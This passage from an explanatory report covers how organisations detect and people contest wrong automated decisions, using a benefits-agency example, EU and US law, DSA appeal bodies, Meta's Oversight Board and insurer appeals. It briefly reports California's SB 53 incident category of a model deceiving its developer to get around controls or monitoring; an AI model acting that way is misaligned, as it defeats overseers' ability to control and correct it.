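| Affected people comparing cases | Unequal treatment of a group that the organisation doesn't record | Isolated errors |
| Journalists | Failures that an organisation plays down or hasn't looked for | Undramatic errors spread thinly over many people |
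| Outside researchers | Flaws that nobody has exploited yet; faults shared by several products | Systems they can't get access to |
| Incident reports | The same failure at several deployers | Events that nobody recognises as an AI failure |

The agency can score complaints like any other detector. Suppose its 200 wrong decisions consist of 120 refusals and 80 overpayments. A fifth of the people wrongly refused (24) complain, and none of those overpaid do. Another 60 people complain about correct refusals. The precision is 24 out of 84, or 29%, slightly better than the monitor's, but the hit rate is only 12%. The agency can still learn a lot from those 24 cases by checking how many its monitor had flagged. If it flagged 12, the monitor is catching half of the errors that claimants notice, not 80%, and the other 12 cases may show what kind of fact it misses. The agency can make this comparison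 whether or not a complaint leads to a formal appeal.

People can also investigate together. The Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues includes a talk by the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami on "everyday oversight", in which users run their own informal tests of a system and pool the results. According to Eslami, this reveals harms that formal audits miss, particularly those affecting marginalised communities. For example, thirty claimants with irregular earnings who compare their decisions in an online group might be able to tell whether the model treats people like them badly, which one claimant can't tell from a single refusal.

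Journalists can test what an organisation tells the public. Babylon Health's AI symptom checker was part of a general practice service in Britain's National Health Service. According to the EDPS, the health-care regulator reported in 2018 that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. In 2020, an investigation by the BBC programme *Newsnight* found that it still couldn't consistently identify critical symptoms.

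### Incident databases and the duty to report

Public databases collect such cases so that one organisation can learn from another's failure, but they differ in what they include. Sidhu and colleagues compare the AI Incident Database, which includes alleged harms and near misses, with the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition requires actual harm. The first accepts submissions from the public, and the second searches reputable news media. It is also unclear how to count incidents. The agency's 2,400 wrong decisions in a year could count as 2,400 incidents or as one with a common cause.

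Some laws require reporting, but only of severe events. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident", defined as a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The high-risk rules have been postponed. Even when they apply, a wrongly refused benefit would count only if it breached fundamental-rights law or led to one of the other harms, and an overpayment would hardly ever count.

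California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. The vendor of the agency's eligibility model would have nothing to report under either state's law because it does not develop the most advanced models.

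All these duties start only once somebody has noticed the incident, so an organisation with poor monitoring has less to report. Near misses also mostly go unreported. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. If a clerk happens to stop a payment that was about to go to the wrong account, there may be no record of it outside the office.

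Nobody knows how many AI incidents go unreported. A method that ecologists use to count animals, *capture–recapture*, can give a rough estimate when two detectors work independently:

*Estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both*

If audits find 30 wrong decisions, complaints find 24 and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 6, or 120. The two lists together contain 48, so about 72 errors are on neither. The estimate is too low if the detectors tend to find the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, where the true total was 1,053, the formula gives 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or 978. The shortfall would probably be much larger for public incident databases, because a failure that reaches the news is likely to appear in several of them, while one that is never reported outside an agency appears in none.

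## What a mandate to decide contested cases has to specify

Of the 84 people who complain to the benefits agency in a month, the model wrongly refused 24. Somebody has to identify those 24, and the agency has to act on that person's decisions even if it disagrees. A mandate sets out the person's powers and duties. Who should hold the mandate depends on what the claimant is disputing.

### Three kinds of dispute

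Suppose the claimant in case 88213, whom the model refused on 14 March for "earnings too high", objects. The objection could take three forms:

| What the claimant says | Kind of dispute | Who can settle it | What a win changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My employer reported one payment twice." | The facts were wrong | An official who can check payroll records | This claim |
| "The regulations average irregular earnings over twelve months, not three." | The agency misapplied the rule | Someone with authority to interpret the regulations, such as an appeals officer or a tribunal | This claim and all others decided with the same setting |
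| "Averaging over three months is unfair to seasonal workers." | The rule itself is unacceptable | The ministry or legislature that made the rule, or a court if the rule breaks higher law | The rule, usually for future claims |

In the first dispute, an official can check the payroll record in a few minutes, and a judge would do it no better. The second dispute is about what the regulations mean and needs no new facts about the claimant. An engineer can confirm that the software averages earnings over three months, but only someone with legal authority can interpret the regulations. In the third dispute, everyone agrees that the agency followed the rule, and the objection is to the rule itself. A reviewer who quietly waived it for one seasonal worker would treat all the others unequally, so the reviewer should uphold the refusal and send the objection to whoever can change the rule. *Regulating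 for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that people should be able to petition for changes to the rules of consequential AI systems, and that the rule-makers should have to respond.

Some rules, such as one that a claim needs a score of 0.60, appear in the software but not in any statute. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that choosing such a threshold is an ethical decision about how much risk of error to accept. A reviewer can't tell from one file whether 0.60 is right, and the vendor shouldn't set the threshold by default when it installs the software. If the agency's leadership publicly adopts the threshold, claimants at least know whose decision to challenge.

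A single complaint may mix all three objections. The first reviewer therefore needs the power to split it and forward the parts, so that nobody loses a good case by sending it to the wrong office.

### Where challenges break down

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five ways in which a challenge to an automated decision can fail. At the agency they would look like this:

1. Opacity: the refusal letter gives no reason.
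2. Explanation without evidence: the letter says "earnings too high", but the claimant can't see which earnings figure the model used.
3. Evidence without a forum: the claimant can prove that the figure is wrong, but nobody has the job of hearing the case.
4. A forum without standards: a reviewer hears the case and can decide it however they like.
5. Standards without remedies: the reviewer agrees that the figure was wrong, and the payment still doesn't resume.

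Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first failure and neglected the rest, especially the second. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about how the system worked or treated people. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had full or partial access to evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. In that one case, public outcry rather than evidence led California's unemployment agency to reverse mass account lockouts.

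The quality of the organisation's explanation made little difference. When people had access to evidence, 92% to 94% of cases succeeded, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four cases in which people had received a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

Two of the cases show how access to information about a system can affect a challenge to it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could compare how hiring software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup had treated different applicants. It found that the software filtered out older ones and obtained a $365,000 settlement. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not examine how the COMPAS software had weighted the inputs to a risk score that influenced his sentence, and the state's supreme court upheld the use of the score.

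But the study can't show that giving people evidence would raise their chances from 9% to 93%, and Stewart doesn't claim that it does. Lawyers turn down cases they don't expect to prove. People who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the matter before anyone records a loss. A judge may also both order disclosure and rule for the claimant because the case was already strong. The US regulator cases are also skewed toward successes, because Stewart drew them from published enforcement actions (consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings), nearly all of which count as successes under Stewart's own definition. Investigations that came to nothing are missing.

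Another 48 cases were still pending. If every pending case with access failed and every pending case without it succeeded, the success rates would be 72% with access and 64% without. This outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much of the gap depends on the pending cases.

The coding has limits too. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and got the same result for access in 94% and for the outcome in 96%. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but it doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how good the claim was.

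The small group without access is the least reliable, with 11 resolved cases in one of Stewart's tables and 13 in another. In the notes, Stewart attributes at least three of the failures, brought by Uber and Lyft drivers, to arbitration agreements. Those cases seem to have failed more because the drivers lacked a forum than because they lacked evidence.

Good evidence about an algorithm also isn't enough if the law recognises no claim. Stewart records six cases against online platforms in which the claimants had full access and still lost, and attributes all six losses to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. However, the Supreme Court decided one of the cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on the scope of anti-terrorism law.

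Of the 102 cases in this collection that succeeded, 101 had evidence. If a mandate gave claimants reasons but no records, nearly all of them would have to succeed without evidence, which happened in only one of these cases.

### Enough to open a case, enough to reverse it

Evidence can justify reviewing a decision without being strong enough to change it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the standard for starting a review a *triggering standard* and the standard for changing the decision an *overturn standard*. They also distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. Advice to earn €200 less a month is an example of recourse, but it is bad advice for someone who already qualified.

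The agency's 84 complaints can illustrate how the triggering standard affects the number of wrongful refusals that are reversed. Suppose a reviewer opens a case whenever the complaint names a specific possible error, and that 22 of the 24 wrongly refused people and 30 of the 60 others do so. The reviewer examines 52 files and, if every review reaches the right answer, reverses 22 refusals. Now suppose the agency requires documentary proof at the outset, which only 8 of the wrongly refused people and 2 of the others can supply. The reviewer examines 10 files and reverses 8 refusals. The share of reviews that end in a reversal rises from 42% to 80%, so the process looks better, but 14 more people go without money they are owed.

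The standard for overturning a decision should be higher than the standard for reviewing one, because a mistaken review takes about an hour and a mistaken reversal can cost months of payments. But the agency shouldn't defend a refusal by citing its model's 98% accuracy, because 29% of the people who complain about a refusal (24 of 84) are right.

Huang and Grote give an example of how someone might show that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. A health model predicts chronic fatigue for a patient because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain less iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. To make this argument, he has to know which pattern the model relied on and understand enough medicine to see why it doesn't fit his case.

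Freiesleben and colleagues rank what a challenger might be able to show, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| What the claimant can show | Their term | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about this person | Normative contestability | A contract proves that a bank deposit was a loan, which the model had no field for |
| The decision isn't what the person's true data warrant | Epistemic contestability | Without the duplicate payment, the score rises from 0.58 to 0.66 |
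| The model decides some similar case wrongly | Somewhere contestability | Earning €5 less a month would have reversed the refusal, for no apparent reason |
| The model's probability is off for some similar case | Somewhere inaccuracy | Supporting a child appears to lower the score |

They prove that three common explanation methods reach only the bottom two rows, even when the person's intuition about the case is correct. One method, the *counterfactual explanation*, describes a small change that would have altered the outcome. Suppose the model refuses someone who earns €1,210 a month but would have paid them at €1,205. If people with such similar incomes should get the same answer, one of the answers is wrong, but it might be the hypothetical payment and not the actual refusal. If the regulations set a limit of €1,208, both answers are right.

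The second method, LIME, approximates the model around one case with a simple formula, which might show that supporting a child lowers the score. The third, Anchors, searches for a set of facts that is enough to determine the model's decision. Both can reveal an error near the claimant's case, but most models make some errors.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. These include proof that the data were wrong and that correcting them would change the result, and relevant facts that the model never considered, such as the loan contract. They show that, with ideal models, considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

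The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the vendor trains 20 models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and 14 would refuse claim 88213 while 6 would pay it. If the data warrant refusal, 30% of the models are wrong about the claim, and if the data warrant payment, 70% are, so a model from this process has at least a 30% chance of getting the claim wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement as a possible ground for reversal. But this minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it can't exceed 50%. The disagreement is therefore an excellent reason to open a case, but it can't by itself establish that the refusal was probably wrong.

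Explanations are more powerful when the complaint is discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, the employer wronged her by relying on race, and Huang and Grote argue that she can demand that the employer revoke the decision. That explanation is hard to get, because many counterfactuals are true at once and the employer can disclose a harmless one, such as "with a PhD, you would have got the interview". Checking every combination of suspect characteristics doesn't scale, because three can be changed in 7 combinations and ten in 1,023.

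Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. Stewart proposes a similar right and illustrates it with an invented applicant, Maria, aged 58, whose score of 0.42 is below a hiring threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Under Stewart's proposal, this result opens an appeal without deciding it, and the employer has to explain the difference. An adjudicator then decides whether the score should have stayed the same and, if so, whether the employer's explanation is good enough.

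Simple data errors don't require any of this. Huang and Grote note that showing people their own data lets them check it directly, whereas a counterfactual reveals a wrong figure only by luck. If the agency's letter stated the earnings the model used, the claimant in case 88213 might spot the duplicate payment at once.

### A sample mandate for the benefits agency

The table drafts a mandate for a reviewer at the agency, with the likely result of leaving out each clause.

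| Clause | Sample wording | If the agency leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The reviewer decides disputes about the facts of a claim and how the rules apply to it, and forwards objections to a rule to the ministry, which must reply. | The reviewer can turn away any awkward case as somebody else's business. |
| Applicants | Claimants and their advisers may apply. Staff may refer decisions that they suspect are wrong in a claimant's favour. | Overpayments hardly ever come up, because the people who receive them don't complain. |
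| Record | The claimant and the reviewer receive the log entry, the data the model read and the rule it applied. The claimant may test up to 50 altered versions of the claim on the same model. | The claimant knows that the earnings were "too high" but not that the model counted a payment twice. |
| Opening a review | The reviewer opens a case if the application names a specific error that could have changed the outcome. | Reviewers can demand proof that only a review would bring to light. |
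| Overturning | The reviewer decides what is more likely than not, on all the evidence, including facts the model never had. | One reviewer reverses whenever there is doubt, another only when there is none. |
| Burden of proof | The agency must justify the refusal. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant wins. | The claimant has to disprove a score that someone else calculated. |
| Missing evidence | If the agency can't produce a record it should have kept, the reviewer presumes that the record would have helped the claimant, unless other evidence shows otherwise. | The agency can gain by losing a record. |
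| Deadlines | The claimant has three months to apply, and the reviewer has 20 working days to decide. If the reviewer is late, payment resumes until there is a decision. | The agency saves money by waiting while the claimant falls behind with the rent. |
| Independence | The reviewer doesn't report to the claims department, and the agency can't remove a reviewer over a decision. | A reviewer who reverses many refusals makes their own manager look bad. |
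| Binding force | The agency carries out the decision within five working days or appeals to the tribunal. | The decision is only advice. |
| Remedies | The reviewer may order payment, arrears and costs, and a search for other claims with the same error. | The claimant wins and still gets nothing for April. |
| Reasons | The reviewer publishes anonymised reasons, and the agency publishes what it changed in response. | The next claimant with the same problem starts from nothing. |

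Abiri recommends several of these clauses for AI systems generally, including short published deadlines, a guarantee that reviewers can see the record, and a public register of appeals and their results. Abiri also says that silence should not count as a refusal. Abiri draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily if they had a say and received an explanation, but doesn't test whether the same holds for appeals against AI.

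The clause on missing evidence is easy to overlook. Suppose the claimant says that the online form of 14 March included a note saying one deposit was a loan from a cousin, who has since died. The agency has overwritten that version of the file, and the current one has no note. The clause tells the reviewer to presume that the note existed, so the agency has to find other evidence that the money was income. Without the clause, the reviewer would have to weigh one person's word against an official record, and would probably uphold the refusal. Stewart suggests a similar presumption against organisations that fail to keep the model version used for a decision. The presumption follows a legal doctrine called *spoliation*, under which the loss of evidence counts against whoever should have preserved it.

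The presumption costs the agency money even when the vendor lost the record, so their contract should make the vendor liable for the cost in those cases. The clauses also have to be consistent with each other. If the agency deletes logs after six months but gives claimants a year to apply, it will have no log for anyone who applies in the second half of that year.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers to secure evidence. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, it can order a company to provide access to an AI system and retain the relevant data, and it can impose daily penalties until the company complies. It must also publish its decisions on non-compliance. Its exclusive mandate covers only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It enforces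 the Act and does not decide individual benefit claims.

For US agencies, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would add each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and version history to the record that courts review. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. The proposal suits disputes about whether an agency may use a model at all. It helps less with claim 88213, because an audit that confirms a 2% error rate doesn't show whether this claim is one of the errors.

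The right to test altered claims is the least tried part of the sample. Stewart proposes the limit of 50 to stop people from working out how to cheat the system, and describes it as a starting point for regulators to adjust. A vendor could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers did with emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks. Most claimants would need help choosing what to test, so Stewart suggests a standard set of tests that runs on request and produces a report in plain language.

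### What EU law already guarantees

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, as it normally would for a benefits agency, that law must provide suitable safeguards itself. A benefits claimant's protection therefore depends on how well the national legislature drafted those safeguards.

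An agency whose caseworkers confirm every refusal can use the word "solely" to argue that the rule does not apply, because a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the scope for this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might cover an eligibility score that caseworkers confirm in forty seconds, but the ruling was about credit scoring.

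In a 2025 case involving the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court ruled that the company must explain, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to people's data in such decisions. Handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In most disputes about accuracy, such a counterfactual explanation can help someone open a case but not win it.

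Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR should be read more broadly, as giving people access to their data, a chance to test the model and information about disagreement among equally good models. They rely partly on Recital 71, a non-binding provision that calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Neither ruling gives anyone a right to test a model.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. Anyone significantly affected by a deployer's decision can ask for an explanation if three conditions hold. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's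 role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

This would cover the agency's caseworkers even if Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But as Mahale points out, it doesn't extend to how the system produced its output, and the provider, which knows most about that, has no duty to the claimant under this article. The article also gives no right to a review or reversal. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. Explanations still matter, because people can't challenge what they don't know about. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), notes that an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court.

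Mahale also points out that the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the duties to keep logs and technical documentation begin in December 2027. Until then, a person could demand an explanation from an organisation that the AI Act does not require to keep the records it would be based on. A deployer could also reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply.

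If Mahale is correct that the right to an explanation already applies, the agency might have to explain its decision on claim 88213 using whatever records it happened to keep. An official could open the current file, see high earnings and write that these were the main reason. If someone had corrected the file since March, the explanation would be sincere but would describe data the model never received.

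Part of the problem will remain after December 2027. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, but logs only have to be kept for six months. A claimant who asks in the seventh month may therefore be entitled to an explanation that nobody can check because the logs have been deleted.

### Reviewers who can advise but not block

Providers also face contested cases. Before a release, testers may object that a new version isn't good enough, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the testers can only advise, the managers responsible for the launch can release it anyway. The testers' mandate would lack binding force even if it included every other clause in the sample mandate, including full access to the evidence.

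Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on users' posts and publishes reasons. In an account of company-run appeals, Abiri cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's finding that such bodies have improved transparency, but that depending on the company can limit their independence, their access to data and what happens after they rule. Abiri concludes that the company shouldn't be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear, and that it must be possible to trace their decisions through to remedies and policy changes. These points about users' appeals apply equally to testers, who can't give useful advice, binding or not, if they see only the test results that the launch team selects.

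A company could leave the final decision on a release to its managers and still give the tester's advice some force. It could require the managers to answer an objection in writing before the release and let the tester take the dispute to the board. It could also let the tester pause a release for a fixed time.

Pausing an update can do harm, because some updates fix errors. Suppose a tester at the agency's vendor can hold back an update for two weeks. If the update would have cut the model's errors from 200 to 100 a month, the pause leads to about 50 extra wrong decisions. If it would have raised errors from 200 to 300 a month, the agency would need roughly six months to notice the increase with 300 audits a month, even using a cumulative sum chart. A pause in which the vendor finds and fixes the fault would then prevent about 600 wrong decisions. On these figures, the tester could be wrong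 about twelve of every thirteen updates they pause without the pauses doing net harm.

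## What happens when decisions are appealed

Most of the evidence on mass appeals against automated decisions comes from social media. Platforms use software to check posts against their rules on matters such as hate speech, nudity and fraud, and human moderators take some of the harder cases. Users appeal millions of these decisions. Most published figures don't separate the software's decisions from the moderators', so they describe the whole moderation system rather than the AI alone.

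Users complain both when a platform removes a harmless post and when it leaves up a harmful one. A hateful post left online has a target who can see the error and contest it, unlike an overpayment by the benefits agency.

### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users two ways to challenge a platform without going to court. The first is a free internal complaints system, which Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to run. Users have at least six months to complain after a platform removes their post, suspends their account or declines to act on something they reported. If the complaint is justified, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform can't decide complaints by software alone.

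Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, either after an internal complaint or instead of one. The body charges users nothing or a nominal fee and normally has 90 days to decide. The platform has to pay the body's fees and engage with it in good faith, but doesn't have to follow its decisions. Like Article 21, the sample mandate for the benefits agency requires independence, but it also makes decisions binding.

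Platforms handle nearly all appeals themselves. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions internally and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. In the same half-year, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than a law, so outside bodies are usually interpreting rules that the platform wrote and can change if it loses.

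People who report other users' posts can have difficulty with both internal complaints and outside disputes. The German campaign group HateAid reported illegal posts to very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, then pursued both routes. It found serious deficiencies, which it describes in *Rights without reach* (2025).

### Ten thousand outside decisions

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board (Tech Policy Press, 2025). It made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) and upheld it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default.

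The results depend heavily on the kind of dispute:

| What the user challenged | Decisions | Decisions after reviewing content | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Failure to remove someone else's post | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Roughly 5,200 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 59% figure mostly reflects posts that platforms left up. The Centre can often review these without the platform's help, because the user can send a link. Account suspensions make up about half of all decisions but only about 5% of the reviewed ones. If the unseen cases of each kind resembled the reviewed ones, the Centre would have overturned about 47% of all decisions. This estimate could be far off if the cases platforms hold back differ from the ones they supply. Without any assumption about the unseen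 cases, the share of platform decisions that deserved to be overturned could be anywhere from 17% to 88%.

A default decision in the user's favour often gives them nothing. If Instagram suspends someone's account and they win the dispute by default, Instagram can still leave the account suspended. Appeals Centre Europe receives messages every week from users who feel that the process has failed them.

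Even after a full review, a platform may not carry out the Centre's decision. Meta restored a Czech photographer's nude portrait, which complied with its rules because the nipples were blurred. But by mid-April 2026, TikTok had still not removed a manipulated news video about the war in Ukraine that the Centre had decided broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. The Centre doesn't receive consistent data on how often platforms carry out its decisions, but it does know what happened to disputes from three organisations that campaign against hate speech. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these disputes. It overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them and is aware of only a handful in which the platform complied.

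User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, systematically asks platforms what they did after its recommendations. An article by Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports the results. The final outcome matched the recommendation in 64.9% of cases overall, but in almost 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These percentages include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change. People who complained got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all have an interest in platforms taking the system seriously.

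### Why platforms withhold content

YouTube said in 2025 that it had not supplied content to Appeals Centre Europe because the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, as The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025) reported. It also said that it had its own appeals system. The Centre had received no content from YouTube by then and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). The two sides later removed the privacy obstacle by signing a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began to send content.

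In cases about suspended accounts, platforms sometimes tell the Centre they can't find the content. The Centre replies that users have provided all the details the platforms agreed were needed to find it. Platforms have also argued that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, but the Centre rejects this argument.

The second argument points to a practical problem, regardless of the law. The Centre asks for the last post that allegedly broke the rules. If an account had five earlier violations, that post may not be enough to judge whether the suspension was fair. The reviewer needs the account's whole enforcement history. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace their decisions from end to end and compile such histories.

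Platforms also spend money and staff time on outside disputes, including inadmissible ones. User Rights declared 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. Some disputes can be settled more cheaply, because User Rights starts each case by showing the platform the user's explanation and inviting it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another.

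### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Users can appeal to the Board only after exhausting Meta's own appeals process, and the Board chooses which cases to hear. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

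The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and how Meta enforces them. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the status of the 317 recommendations it had made since 2021:

| Status on 18 August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
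| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without publishing proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

The remaining two were probably awaiting a first response, a category that appears in the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*.

Meta's response to the Board's recommendations looks very different depending on what is counted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* counts 81% of 309 recommendations as ones it has committed to implementing or whose feasibility it will explore. The Board puts the share that Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already does at 74%. Published evidence shows full or partial implementation of 107 recommendations, or 34%. This last figure is the most useful for judging whether the advice changes anything, though it may miss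 changes Meta didn't document publicly.

*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta, which had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Of the 89 that Meta was still tracking in the second half of that year, it had completed 21, was working on 49, classed 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on two. Thirty of the 89 concerned enforcement, the category most directly related to the software and its reviewers, and Meta had completed seven of those.

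Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) lists the company's response to each of the Board's recommendations. Meta has agreed to audit the training data of its hate-speech systems for hateful uses of emojis. It has refused to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. In January 2026 it said it would assess whether it could feasibly adopt a very basic safeguard, stopping human reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions. That entry was still marked "in progress" in June.

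Meta can also follow part of the Oversight Board's advice and postpone the rest. The Board set conditions for expanding Community Notes, a programme in which users add context to posts. When Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, the Board welcomed the cautious start but said it had still not received the report it requested on how Meta would decide which countries were safe for a full launch (Oversight Board, 2026).

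The Board's advice probably affects far more people than its rulings on single posts. One recommendation led Meta to let users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people started the exercise within three months, and more than 80% of those on Facebook finished it.

Other effects are harder to attribute. The Board found that after Meta relaxed its ban on the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr"), the daily number of posts with over 50,000 views that contained the word was 19.5% higher. But the comparison covers different months before and after the change, and events in the Middle East could also have affected how often people used the word.

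### Appeals against health insurers

US health insurance provides another large set of appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide public health cover, mainly to people over 65, and they often require approval before a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the plans' reports to the government for 2023. Insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or about 306,000. The other 2.8 million denials were not appealed.

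Sometimes an insurer's denial is reversed because the doctor supplied a document on appeal that was missing from the original request, so a reversal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had. But many of the people who never appealed might have won too.

The government data don't record whether software played any part in a denial. In 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over its use of nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the tool's predictions to cut off care too early, that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. If the plaintiffs' figures were right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Those reversals would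 be good grounds for investigating the tool, but they wouldn't show how many of the 9,980 unappealed denials were wrong.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate covers only the decisions that people appealed. Suppose a benefits agency's model makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. If claimants appeal 100 decisions and the reviewer correctly overturns 59, the overturn rate is 59%, and the other 141 wrong decisions stand.

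A change in the overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. In the second row of the table, the agency simplifies its appeal form and more people use it. In the third, the vendor halves the model's errors, while people appeal wrong and right decisions about as often as before.

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Wrong decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
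| Starting point | 200 | 100 | 59 | 59% | 141 |
| Simpler appeal form | 200 | 240 | 100 | 42% | 100 |
| Better model | 100 | 71 | 30 | 42% | 70 |

The overturn rate falls to 42% in both cases, although the model improved in only one. A manager who wanted a low rate could also get one by discouraging people with strong grounds from appealing.

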